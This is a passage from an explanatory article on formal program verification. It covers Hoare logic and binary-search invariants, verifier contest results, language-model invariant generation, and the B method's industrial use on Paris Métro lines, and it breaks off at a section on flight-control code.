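# Automatic Program Verification: Where It Is Used Commercially, What Limits It, and Whether It Could Support Self-Modifying AI

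## What does it mean to verify a program?

Program verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property in every execution that a model of the program allows. The property may be modest, such as never dividing by zero, or a complete account of what the program should compute. For decades engineers used verification mainly in a few fields where errors have serious consequences, such as train control, avionics and cryptography. In 2026 AI agents began to write proofs about existing software on a much larger scale. This bears on the once mostly theoretical question of whether an AI system that changes its own code could prove a new version safe before running it.

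Most programmers check their work by testing, which means running the program on an input and comparing the result with the right answer. As Meyer points out in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*, one failing test proves that a program is wrong, but even a million passing tests prove nothing about the next input. Trying every input is rarely an option. A routine that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. A program that reads a megabyte of data has more than 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) compares that number with the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

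A proof can cover every possible input because we can write it by reasoning about the program's text, without running the program. For example, we can prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even without testing each pair, because (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1) for all integers a and b. Proofs about programs work the same way but involve keeping track of more details.

### A specification for binary search

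Binary search finds a value x in a sorted array (a row of n numbers in positions 0 to n − 1). It compares x with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain x, and repeats. Searching a billion elements takes about 30 comparisons.

```
lo = 0
hi = n
while lo < hi:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2          # rounded down
    if a[mid] < x:    lo = mid + 1
    elif a[mid] > x:  hi = mid
    else:             return mid
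return -1
```

The variables lo and hi mark the range still being searched, from lo up to but not including hi. The program is short, but people often get it wrong. *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026) recounts that when Jon Bentley set it as an exercise for professional programmers at IBM and Bell Labs, about 90% still had bugs in their code after half an hour of testing and fixing. A 1988 study found correct code in only 5 of 20 textbooks.

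Checking whether the program is correct requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Here it has two parts. The *precondition*, which must hold when the program starts, is that the array a is sorted in ascending order, with repeats allowed. The *postcondition*, which must hold when the program finishes, is that the result is either a position where a contains x, or −1, in which case x occurs nowhere in a.

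A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If someone passes in an unsorted array, the program may return −1 even though x is there, and still meet its specification. Worse, the postcondition as worded allows a program to overwrite the whole array with some other number and then return −1, since x no longer occurs in it. Dafny, the language in which Dasdan verifies binary search, prevents this by letting a routine modify only what it declares it will modify. In a language without such a rule, whoever writes the specification has to remember to add that the array is unchanged.

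### Triples and invariants

The standard notation for such claims is the *Hoare triple*, {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) originally wrote it as P {C} Q. Because a triple only covers runs that finish, a program that loops forever satisfies every triple, and termination has to be proved separately.

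Hoare gave a rule for each kind of command. The rule for assignment works backwards: take the condition wanted afterwards and replace the variable by the expression assigned to it. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, gives the example

{1 ≤ x + 1 ≤ 10} x := x + 1 {1 ≤ x ≤ 10}.

This reduces a question about running code to one about inequalities. Another rule covers commands that run in sequence. If the first command guarantees the condition the second requires, their two triples combine into one.

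Loops are harder to verify because the number of rounds may not be known in advance. The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true before and after every round. Suppose that whenever the invariant I and the loop condition B are both true, running the loop body C once leaves I true. Then, by induction on the number of rounds, if the loop starts with I true and eventually ends, I will still be true and B will be false. In triples, {I and B} C {I} implies {I} while B do C {I and not B}.

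For binary search the invariant has three clauses:

- 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ n;
- every element before position lo is smaller than x;
- every element from position hi onward is larger than x.

At the start lo is 0 and hi is n, so no elements lie before lo or from hi onward, and the last two clauses hold because they have no elements to apply to. In each round lo < hi, so the midpoint satisfies lo ≤ mid < hi. If a[mid] is smaller than x, then so is everything before it, because the array is sorted, and the program can safely set lo to mid + 1. If a[mid] is larger than x, so is everything after it, and the program can safely set hi to mid. Otherwise a[mid] equals x, and returning mid satisfies the postcondition. If the loop ends without finding x, lo equals hi, so every element lies either before lo, where all elements are smaller than x, or from hi onward, where all are larger. The array therefore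 doesn't contain x, and −1 is the correct answer.

The program also stops, because the distance hi − lo shrinks in every round and cannot fall below zero. One of Meyer's deliberately faulty versions shows why this must be proved separately. It sets lo to mid instead of mid + 1. When it searches the array [0, 0] for 1, it checks the first element over and over and never returns.

Someone had to think of that invariant, and Meyer admits he has no recipe for finding one. No algorithm can answer every question of this kind for every program, so tools combine several proof methods and often need human hints.

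The idea is almost as old as the stored-program computer. Alan Turing presented it in a talk called "Checking a large routine" in Cambridge on 24 June 1949, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. His example was a routine that computed factorials using only addition. The programmer would write down assertions about the machine's state at chosen points, so that a checker could verify each step independently, and name a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. Robert Floyd rediscovered the method in 1967. He attached assertions to the arrows of a flowchart and stated the logical formulas that must be true for each assertion to follow from the ones before it. Hoare then applied the method to program text instead of flowcharts. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, restates Turing's routine with modern invariants and proves it in Why3, a current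 verification tool.

### A proved program with a bug

The argument for binary search relied on lo ≤ mid < hi. This is true for mathematical integers, since the average of two numbers lies between them. But Java and most C compilers store an ordinary integer in 32 bits, and the largest value that fits is 2,147,483,647. If lo is 1,500,000,000 and hi is 2,000,000,000, both fit, but their sum of 3,500,000,000 is too large, and in Java it wraps around to −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, so the program tries to access an element at a negative position.

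In an array of two billion elements, the trouble would start sooner, in the second round of any search that moves into the upper half, when lo is 1,000,000,001.

The software engineer Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that this bug had sat in Java's standard library for about nine years, in code that Bloch had written, until it broke somebody's program. The same line was in Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*, in a version that Bentley had both proved correct and tested, and there it escaped notice for two decades. It shows up only in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, which hardly anyone had in the 1980s. The repaired line is

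```
mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2
```

which for the numbers above gives 1,750,000,000. It is safe because of the invariant: as 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the difference hi − lo is never larger than hi, and no step of the calculation leaves the permitted range.

Bloch sensibly concluded that a program must be tested as well as proved, but testing had not caught this bug either. Bentley's proof was sound for a machine with unlimited integers. Meyer notes that Bentley had partly recognized this limitation, calling the proof "unfinished by some standards" and asking how one would rule out "word overflow". Turing's 1949 proof had the same limitation. The factorial had to stay below 2⁴⁰ to fit in the machine, and Turing remarked that "this condition has been ignored", as Leroy's reproduction of the paper shows.

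Current tools can check for overflow quickly once the overflow condition is part of what has to be proved. In *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*, Marché and Filliâtre ran a verifier on the old midpoint line in C, and it could not prove that lo + hi stays in range. In *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, Erkok gave the line to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether certain formulas about numbers, arrays and bits can be satisfied. The solver found a counterexample, a pair of values whose computed midpoint is −4,097, and then proved the repaired line correct for all 32-bit values with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi. Checking the overflow condition of a 32-bit binary search took 0.03 seconds, according to a proof log in Debian's copy of Why3.

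Someone still has to write the right condition. Dasdan's Dafny code asserts that the midpoint never exceeds the 32-bit limit. Dasdan describes the verified assertion as a guarantee against the overflow bug, but the faulty line, (lo + hi)/2, would pass the same check, because Dafny's integers are unbounded and the midpoint stays under the limit even when the sum exceeds it. To catch the bug, an assertion would have to bound the sum. Dasdan's program is safe because it uses the repaired line.

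### What a proof rests on

The flaw in Bentley's proof was in its *environment model*, the formal description of whatever the program interacts with, including the processor and its arithmetic, the operating system, and the users. Hoare's paper had already offered a remedy. It proposed a separate axiom for each of three things a computer might do when a number grows too large (stop, stick at the maximum, or wrap around to zero), so that any proof that depended on one of these behaviors would have to include its axiom explicitly.

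The programming language is also part of the environment. Bloch's first fix for C added the two numbers as signed integers and corrected the result afterwards. In 2008 a reader, Antoine Trux, pointed out that the C standard leaves the result of an overflowing signed addition undefined, so the fix was not guaranteed to work. Bloch changed it to use unsigned arithmetic.

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. It includes the environment model, the specification, the hardware, the compiler (unless someone has verified it separately), and the *proof checker*, which accepts or rejects a finished proof. Specialists worry least about the proof checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, observes that it is a small amount of code and will reject an invalid proof whoever wrote it, including an AI agent. The remaining difficulty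 is in the specification, and in whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

In industrial work, the trusted base can be large enough to need a written list. NVIDIA's *Prerequisites and Assumptions* lists what the chip maker assumes when it verifies programs in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. One assumption is that no two parts of the software access the same data in conflicting ways at the same time. The software's designers have to ensure this because the tool does not prove it. Some verified systems have failed in practice because an assumption of this kind was false.

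### From "never crashes" to "does exactly this"

"Verified" can mean very different amounts of assurance, depending on the property. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide from the company that develops the SPARK tools, arranges the possibilities as a ladder with five rungs. Applied to binary search, it looks like this:

| Level | What the tools or proofs establish | For binary search |
|---|---|---|
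| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK language | Nothing yet about results |
| Bronze | No variable is read before it has a value; no unintended access to shared data | lo and hi have values before the loop starts |
| Silver | No run-time errors such as overflow, division by zero or access outside an array | The old midpoint line fails here |
| Gold | Selected key properties hold | For example: any position returned does contain x |
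| Platinum | The program meets its full functional specification | Also: −1 comes back only if x is absent |

Silver takes much less work than Platinum, but it also proves much less. For binary search, it needs only the repaired midpoint and the first clause of the invariant, 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ n, and the proof works whether or not the array is sorted. A one-line program that always returns −1 never crashes and never reports a wrong position, so it passes every level up to and including Gold, as the table defines it, and fails only the full specification.

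AdaCore recommends Silver as the default target for critical software and Gold for the parts with particular safety or security requirements. Platinum is rare because of its cost, and usually covers small pieces of an application. The Silver guarantee does not cover a program that runs out of memory. Even full functional correctness may leave out something the user wanted. A program that searches the array one element at a time, taking up to a billion steps where binary search takes 30, meets the specification above.

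## How much of the proving can a machine do without human help?

A machine can do all of the proving for many programs and properties, but a theorem Turing published in 1936 implies that no machine can do it for every program.

### What the halting problem rules out

Suppose a routine halts(p, x) could always tell correctly whether a program p eventually stops on an input x. We could then write the following program, whose input is the text of another program:

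```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):   loop forever
    else:             stop
```

When contrary runs on its own text, it stops if halts returns "no" and runs forever if halts returns "yes". Both answers are wrong, so the routine halts cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every non-trivial property of a program's behavior. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and behavior means what a program computes, not how it is written. One such property is returning −1 on at least one input. To find out whether p stops on x, we could write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on x, discards the result and returns −1. The new program returns −1 exactly when p stops on x, so a method that could always tell whether a program can return −1 would solve the halting problem.

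The theorem forbids a single method that always answers, and always answers correctly, for every program. It leaves open whether a proof exists for any particular program, and the proof of binary search shows that some do. An AI system building its own successor would need a proof about one program, and it could write that program in a way that makes the proof easy. (Löb's theorem sets a separate limit on systems that reason about their own proofs.)

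The theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but a single megabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000 possible states, which is too many to check in practice.

Tool builders get around the theorem by relaxing one of its conditions. They can restrict the programs, as SPARK does, or restrict the property to one that a machine can decide, such as "no failure in the first 100 rounds of this loop". They can also let the tool raise false alarms or return "don't know", or they can supply it with hints from a person or an AI model. The main verification methods combine these concessions in different ways.

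### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values, so one run covers many executions. In the simplest version, the analyzer keeps an interval for each variable, from its smallest possible value to its largest.

```
i = 0
while i < 100:
    i = i + 1
```

Before the loop, i lies in [0, 0]. After one round the interval is [0, 1], then [0, 2]. Following every round would be slow here, and would never end for a loop without a fixed limit. The analyzer therefore *widens* the interval by replacing the upper end with infinity once it detects that this end keeps growing. The result, [0, ∞), is safe but loose, so another pass tightens it. The loop condition cuts the interval to [0, 99] inside the loop, adding 1 gives [1, 100], and including the starting value gives [0, 100]. The analyzer has now found the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ 100 without human help. Since the loop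 ends only when i is at least 100, i must then be exactly 100.

The price is false alarms:

```
if c:   d = 1
else:   d = -1
y = 10 / d
```

Here d is never zero. But the smallest interval that contains both 1 and −1 is [−1, 1], which also contains 0, so the analyzer warns of a possible division by zero. Someone then has to inspect the warning or choose a finer representation, which keeps the two branches separate but takes more time and memory.

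*Formal Verification of Complex Software Systems* (Beckert, Denninger and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as very fast on comparatively large systems but unable to prove some true properties. It suits general properties such as the absence of overflow, which don't require a specification of the particular program. Aircraft makers use one such analyzer, Astrée. An analyzer can only prove properties that its chosen representation can express, and intervals cannot express a property like "the output is sorted".

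### Model checking

Model checking explores the states a program can reach, where a state gives a value to every variable. Three 32-bit variables already allow 2⁹⁶ states, a problem known as state explosion. *Bounded* model checking avoids it by looking only at the first so many rounds of each loop. Consider this program:

```
x = 3
while more_input():
    x = x + 7
assert x != 700
```

With a bound of 100, the tool writes out the loop body 100 times and turns the result into one formula, which has a solution only if x can equal 700 after at most 100 rounds. A solver finds no solution, since x goes from 696 to 703. This proves that x never equals 700 in the first 100 rounds, but it doesn't cover later rounds.

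The assertion holds for unlimited integers, because x always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. With 32-bit integers that wrap around, it fails after 3,681,400,639 rounds, far more than any practical bound would cover. But a bounded check misses nothing if the loop is sure to end within the bound. Binary search, for example, needs at most 31 rounds for any array whose length fits in a Java `int`.

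A second technique covers all rounds by simplifying the program. Suppose we want to show that the following code never closes a file it has not opened:

```
if n > 0:   f = open("log")
...                          # n does not change here
if n > 0:   close(f)
```

The tool starts with a crude model that ignores n and records only whether the file is open. In this model, a run can skip the first line and still execute the last, closing an unopened file. The tool checks this counterexample against the real program and finds that it would need n to be both positive and not positive. So it adds the fact "n > 0" to the model, and the bad run disappears. Since the model allows every run of the real program and perhaps more, a model without bad runs proves that the program never closes an unopened file. This technique is called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*.

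A person supplies the property to be proved and often a model of the program's environment, such as the operating system. The rest is automatic, but it may never finish. On the loop that adds 7, a tool might rule out x = 3 as a way of reaching 700, then x = 10, then x = 17, and continue indefinitely without ever deriving the general fact that adding 7 doesn't change the remainder when x is divided by 7.

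### Deductive verification

Deductive verification turns code and specification into logical formulas. The tool starts from the condition wanted at the end and works backwards through the code, computing at each command the *weakest precondition*, the least that must be true beforehand to guarantee the result. Hoare's assignment rule does this for a single assignment. For a branch, the tool treats both cases:

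```
if a > b:   m = a
else:       m = b
# wanted: m >= a and m >= b
```

The weakest precondition is that if a > b, then a ≥ a and a ≥ b, and if a ≤ b, then b ≥ a and b ≥ b. This formula no longer mentions m or any command. A formula like this, whose truth implies that the code meets its specification, is called a *verification condition*. The tool gives the condition's negation to an SMT solver. If no values satisfy the negation, the condition is always true. If some values do, they are a counterexample. The solver may also run out of time, which is common for conditions about "every element" of an array.

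A loop blocks the backward calculation, so the programmer writes an invariant, and the tool produces three conditions. For the loop that adds 7, with the invariant "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7", they are:

- 3 leaves remainder 3;
- if x leaves remainder 3, so does x + 7;
- if x leaves remainder 3, then x is not 700.

The original question about an unlimited number of rounds has become three small arithmetic problems. An SMT solver can solve all three almost instantly if integers can be arbitrarily large.

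Dafny, SPARK's prover and Verus, a verifier for Rust, all work roughly this way. People write the specifications, the invariants and sometimes intermediate steps, and the solver does the rest. When it fails, the programmer may struggle to see why. Beckert and colleagues note that users have little influence over the search and find it hard to relate a solver's response to the source code. Proofs can also break after harmless changes to the code. In a June 2026 talk, the developers of Lean, a proof assistant, said that Leonardo de Moura, who created the widely used SMT solver Z3, started Lean in 2013 after finding solver proofs too brittle for whole programs.

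### Proof assistants

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an AI agent writes the proof, and the proof checker accepts or rejects it. Here is a small program in Lean, with a proof that it doubles its input:

```
def double : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => double n + 2

theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by
  induction n with
  | zero      => rfl
  | succ k ih => simp only [double]; omega
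```

The author states the theorem and chooses induction on n. The first case, n = 0, follows by calculation. In the second, the author may assume the result for k (an assumption called ih) and must prove it for k + 1. The command "simp only" unfolds the definition, and "omega", an automatic procedure for linear arithmetic, finishes the case.

A proof assistant can express almost any mathematical property, including some far beyond what an SMT solver can handle. Beckert and colleagues cite proofs about the floating-point arithmetic of x86 processors as one achievement, but note that the most expressive tools normally require the most manual work. For most of the field's history, a shortage of people who could write such proofs limited this work. AI agents have recently begun to ease that shortage.

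Generating verification conditions inside a proof assistant would combine the automation of Dafny with a small trusted base, but the Lean developers acknowledge that this has scaled badly, in Rocq as well as in Lean. Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, reduced the problem to a tiny test. A program reads a number b, copies it to a, and then repeats two commands n times, first adding a to itself and then subtracting b from a. Each repetition leaves a unchanged, and the task is to prove that a still equals the input at the end. With Lean's standard proof machinery, the time needed for the proof grew faster than the length of the program.

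Dafny's generator is an ordinary program that its users trust, whereas a proof assistant has to justify each step in a form that its checker accepts. The description of the program's state also grows with every assignment, and if the tool copies or re-examines the whole description at each step, doubling the program's length can quadruple the work. SymM, a new Lean framework, shares repeated parts of formulas and reuses earlier simplifications. On Erbsen's test, its running time grew only in proportion to program length, up to n = 1,000.

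Velvet, a verifier in the style of Dafny built inside Lean, used to run about three times slower than Dafny. In preliminary results with SymM, it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. This suggests that much of the slowdown came from how the proof assistants were engineered and was not an unavoidable result of keeping the trusted base small.

### The annual contest

Since 2012, developers of automatic verifiers have compared their tools in a yearly contest, SV-COMP. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports the latest results. The main part had 36,402 tasks, each with a C program, one property and a known answer. The property held in 24,567 of them. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task, and no human help. Tools earned two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported violation, and lost 16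 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof.

| Tasks | Number | Winner | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A marked error point is unreachable | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 56% | 2 | 0 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 92% | 0 | 2 |
| Concurrent programs | 3,124 | Deagle | 80% | 1 | 3 |
| No integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 83% | 1 | 0 |
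| Code from real systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 44% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 36,402 | UAutomizer | 45% | 7 | 3 |

UAutomizer won overall, although CPAchecker, in second place, solved 59% of the tasks. The scoring gives small categories as much weight as large ones in the same group, so the Hardness category, with 6,789 tasks, counted for no more than a category of 49 tasks. CPAchecker earned 8,628 points in Hardness, and UAutomizer earned 664.

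The winners rarely gave wrong answers, but a few of their proofs were wrong. Concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once, caused the most trouble. The third-placed tool on these programs, iekke, solved 79% of the tasks but produced 22 wrong proofs and 44 false alarms. A wrong proof comes from an error in the verifier or in its model of C. Many of these tools rely on much more code being correct than a proof checker does.

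Abstract interpretation is also fast. Goblint, which relies on it, correctly proved 10,364 tasks in 24 hours of processor time, while UAutomizer proved 11,686 but took 200 hours. Goblint earned all its points from proofs rather than from finding bugs, as one might expect of a method that can raise false alarms.

How impressive the percentages are depends on the programs. More than a quarter of all tasks come from Juliet, a public collection of small artificial programs with and without planted flaws. CPAchecker scored the maximum of 4,709 points on Juliet's memory-safety tasks, according to SV-COMP's published results (2026). On the memory safety of coreutils, the basic command-line programs of Linux systems, no tool scored more than 26 points out of 231. On Intel's TDX module, software that isolates virtual machines from the computer that hosts them, the best score was 71 out of 1,014. Scores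 were much higher on Linux device drivers, where Mopsa scored 3,456 out of 4,440 on the largest set.

Most of the contest's properties are also modest, such as the absence of overflow or invalid memory access, so a high score is weak evidence that a tool could prove that a program does everything its users want.

### Finding invariants

A loop invariant must be weak enough to be true in every iteration and strong enough to imply the result. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the assertion that x is not 700. The invariant x > 0 is correct but doesn't help, because 700 is also greater than zero. A correct invariant that does prove the assertion is that x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, since 700 is divisible by 7.

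An invariant must also be *inductive*, meaning that if it is true before a round of the loop, that is enough to prove it true afterwards. Some true statements fail this test. In binary search, "everything before lo is smaller than x" can be shown to stay true after a round only if we also know that the array is sorted. Finding an invariant therefore often means finding several facts that support one another, and these may not appear anywhere in the program's text. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant in every case, but checking a proposed one is usually much easier. This makes the problem attractive for language models, because a bad guess wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

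Wei and colleagues tested nine language models, none newer than 2025, on 866 programs with loops from SV-COMP. Each model proposed one invariant per program. UAutomizer then tried to determine, in parallel, whether the invariant is always true and whether the assertion holds if the invariant is assumed. The best model, GPT-5.2, proposed an invariant that UAutomizer could prove for 710 programs. The weakest, a small Llama model, did so for 342.

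GPT-5.2's invariants mostly helped by making the proving faster. With a 60-second limit, they let the system solve 21 programs that UAutomizer could not solve alone, but with a 500-second limit, they added only one. This may be due as much to the test as to the model, since UAutomizer had to prove each proposed invariant without further help, and the system got only one invariant per program even when there were several loops.

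Programs whose loops interact are harder still, because one loop's invariant may depend on another's. *InvWeaver* (2026) uses deductive feedback to find invariants for such programs.

### How little a person needs to write

The Spoq2 system shows how far automation can go on real system software when people supply the invariants. In *Highly Automated Verification of Security Properties for Unmodified System Software*, Yang, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used it to verify four unmodified codebases. RMM and TF-A are firmware that helps protect confidential virtual machines on Arm processors. SeKVM is the core of a system that runs virtual machines under Linux, and Komodo isolates protected programs from the operating system.

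The main property was that secrets do not leak. To prove it, Spoq2 compares two runs that differ only in secret data and checks that an outsider can never tell them apart. Yang and colleagues give the example of a function that returns a page of secret memory to the untrusted side. If the page is in use, the function erases it and marks it as free. Otherwise, it does nothing. Two runs with two possible paths each give four combinations to check. But whether the page is in use is not secret, so both runs must take the same path, which leaves only two combinations. When both runs erase the page, both leave zeros behind, so the solver has almost nothing left to prove. If the programmer had forgotten to erase the page, the solver would produce a counterexample.

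Spoq2 applies this kind of pruning throughout. Without some of its simplifications, parts of the proofs for RMM and TF-A had not finished after two days. Spoq2 also hides operations on individual bits, which are slow for SMT solvers to handle. System software often packs an address and several yes-or-no flags into one 64-bit number. Once the user has described the layout, Spoq2 can treat the address and the flags as separate values.

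| Codebase | Lines of code | Lines written for the proof | Of these, loop invariants and termination measures | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMM | 5,500 | 2,000 | 82 | 4 h 15 min |
| TF-A | 10,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 1 h 24 min |
| SeKVM | 4,000 | 1,300 | 26 | 48 min |
| Komodo | 1,500 | 1,400 | 10 | 40 s |

An earlier project needed 10,300 lines for a prototype of RMM about half the size. Most of the lines for Spoq2 describe the machine's registers and memory and how programs read and write them. The loops needed few lines because they were simple. All 19 in SeKVM count upwards to a fixed limit. Code with more complicated loops would need more human help.

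The verification also found two previously unknown bugs in SeKVM, one of them a missing lock on a table that controls access to memory. The developers confirmed and fixed both. Spoq2's trusted base is larger than a proof assistant's because it includes Z3, Spoq2's own 9,000-line checker and the user's description of the machine. Spoq2 also cannot prove that a system stays available under attack.

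The hardest task for humans was stating the security properties as invariants that every operation preserves. The invariants took only 74 to 510 lines per codebase, but Yang and colleagues call revising them the most laborious part of the work. It took weeks and required a deep understanding of both the systems and formal methods.

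## Why do railways and aircraft makers use formal proof?

Railways and aircraft makers use formal proof mainly because they must convince a regulator that their software is safe, and testing alone cannot do that for the most critical functions. The target for those functions is less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. *When testing is not enough*, by Moy and Aiello, recounts a 1991 calculation by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA that engineers would have to run a program for more than a century to demonstrate such a low rate, even with 10,000 copies running at once.

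### Bugs that the tests had missed

The Paris transport operator, RATP, turned to formal proof because SACEM, a system that controls train speeds on the RER A commuter line, behaved unsafely in track trials after it had passed its tests and its validation had ended (Bonvoisin, 2016, *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*). A few experts, including the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial, then wrote a mathematical model of the finished code and reasoned about it without a proof tool. They found about 20 unsafe scenarios (Bonvoisin, 2017, slides for *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*). Engineers corrected these before the system began carrying passengers in 1989, and nobody had found another by 2016.

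Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009) report in *Verification and Formal Methods* that validating the whole system took about 100 person-years. The signalling engineers could not read the formal specification, so the verifiers had to translate it into French by hand.

RATP decided to use proof from the start on its next big project, the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro. In 1993 it paid for the development of Atelier B, a set of tools for Abrial's *B method*, and in 1995 it required the supplier, Matra Transport (now part of Siemens), to use the method.

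### Refining a model into code

In the B method, engineers write the same program several times. The first version is abstract, and the last is simple enough for a tool to translate into Ada or C. Each version must *refine* the one before, meaning it does only what the earlier version allowed.

Suppose a station has eight tracks, and a controller has to assign a free one to each arriving train. In simplified notation, the first version might be:

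```
free ⊆ {1, ..., 8}            # invariant

assign():                     # requires that free is not empty
    choose any t in free
    free := free - {t}
    return t
```

This version does not specify which free track the train gets. The tool computes verification conditions, which B users call *proof obligations*. One obligation is to show that the operation preserves the invariant. It does, because removing a track from the set still leaves a subset of the eight. Each call to assign also requires a proof that some track is free at that moment.

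The second version replaces "choose any t in free" with "t := min(free)". The new obligation is that the smallest member of a non-empty set belongs to the set. The third version replaces the set with something a computer can store directly, an array of yes-or-no values:

```
busy[1..8]                    # t is in free exactly when busy[t] is false

assign():
    t := 1
    while busy[t]:  t := t + 1
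    busy[t] := true
    return t
```

The comment on the first line is an invariant that links the two versions. The engineers have to prove that the loop never runs past track 8, that it stops at the lowest-numbered free track, and that the invariant still holds at the end. If a programmer forgot the line "busy[t] := true", the last proof would fail, because the set would no longer contain t while the array showed it as free. In service, a controller with this error would send the next train to an occupied track.

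The proof is only useful if the first version is much simpler than the last. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, therefore advise keeping the specification abstract, because otherwise engineers end up proving that a copy matches its original. They also note that a program developed with B cannot meet the highest safety level by itself, because the computer running it can fail. Their company, CLEARSY, which maintains Atelier B, sells a controller that runs four copies of each function on two processors. Two different translation chains produce the copies, so a fault in one compiler is unlikely to corrupt all four in the same way.

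### What happened on Line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998. Its builders used B for the safety-critical third of the software, which starts and stops the trains and opens the doors. Woodcock and colleagues reproduce Abrial's figures for this project and for a later one, the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport:

| | Line 14 (1998) | Roissy shuttle (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
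| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proved automatically | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Human work on the remaining proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

In both projects, people proved a little over 300 obligations per person-month, or about 15 per working day. The shuttle needed less manual proof even though it had nearly twice as much code. Other accounts of Line 14 give somewhat different figures. For instance, Leuschel (2021), in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*, puts the share of obligations proved automatically at 83%.

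Automatic proof sometimes depends on mathematical rules that the engineers add. Lecomte and colleagues report 3,000 added rules for a typical train-protection program with 23,000 obligations, and people had to prove 15% of those rules by hand. A false rule could let the prover accept a false obligation, so the rules need as much care as the program.

The builders of Line 14 skipped unit tests, which check each small piece of a program, and tested only larger parts. According to Lecomte and colleagues, nobody found a bug in the proved software after the proof was complete, whether in those tests, in trials on the track or in service. CLEARSY has an interest in saying so, but the operator's account agrees. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that the software had never needed a modification, and Leuschel reported in 2021 that it was still at version 1.0. The line had grown in 2003, 2007 and 2020, presumably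 with changes only to the data that describe the track. Line 14 began carrying passengers under a new automation system in February 2024, according to Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of Line 14 in Paris*.

Line 14's clean record does not show how much proof contributed, because the line also had careful engineers and an attentive customer. RATP's later work allows a better comparison. Since 2010, RATP has used its own proof tools to check suppliers' train-control software, including the software for Lines 5 and 13, independently of the suppliers' validation. Bonvoisin says that each time the tools revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed. RATP has a stake in the method because it developed it, but as the operator it would also have had to run trains with those bugs.

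The evidence on cost is thinner. For the Canarsie line in New York, a post on the System Safety mailing list, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, gives 28 person-months for writing the requirements formally and nine each for refinement, interactive proof and functional testing, so the requirements took about half the effort. Didier Essamé and Daniel Dollé, two Siemens engineers who worked on that line, concluded that B was cheaper than conventional development once validation was included, at least for a team with their experience. In Woodcock and colleagues' survey of 54 projects that had used formal methods, 92% reported better quality, but only 10% had any view on cost, and slightly more of those reported an increase than a decrease.

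### How far the method has spread

About 30% of the world's radio-based train-control systems use B, according to Leuschel. Most of these are Alstom's Urbalis 400, which runs on more than 100 metro lines. RATP has also used B on Lines 1, 4 and 13 in Paris. *Formal Methods for Safety Critical Systems* (Lecomte, 2024) lists the new Lines 15 to 18 as planned users.

B has been less successful in interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes through switches. RATP tried modelling its interlocking rules in B but found the language too unfamiliar to signalling engineers. It turned to model checking, which could work on the suppliers' own designs. The Swedish company Prover sells model-checking tools, and *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, lists projects using Prover's methods in Sweden, Norway, China, France and Canada.

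Railways also apply formal methods to data. A correct program will still let a train go too fast if someone has entered the wrong position for a switch. A line can have 100,000 such values, which must satisfy about 1,000 rules and keep changing during construction. People used to spend six months or more checking them. Once the rules are written in B's mathematical language, a model checker does it in minutes. In one trial, it found four errors in a data set that was supposed to contain three. In 2019 a French high-speed train took a switch at La Milesse too fast because of data errors that human checkers had missed, and the national accident investigators later endorsed automatic validation.

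A safety proof does little to show that trains will run, since a controller that never lets a train leave the station is safe. The opening of Line 18 has been delayed repeatedly, and in November 2026 the head of the regional transport authority called the planned December date "very compromised" and told Alstom to make its software reliable, as Boursorama's *Grand Paris Express* (2026) reported. Alstom had insisted in October that everything worked, according to Boursorama, and none of the parties would say what was wrong. The fault may be outside the parts for which engineers planned to use B, as the automation system also runs the stations' doors and lighting.

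### Flight-control code

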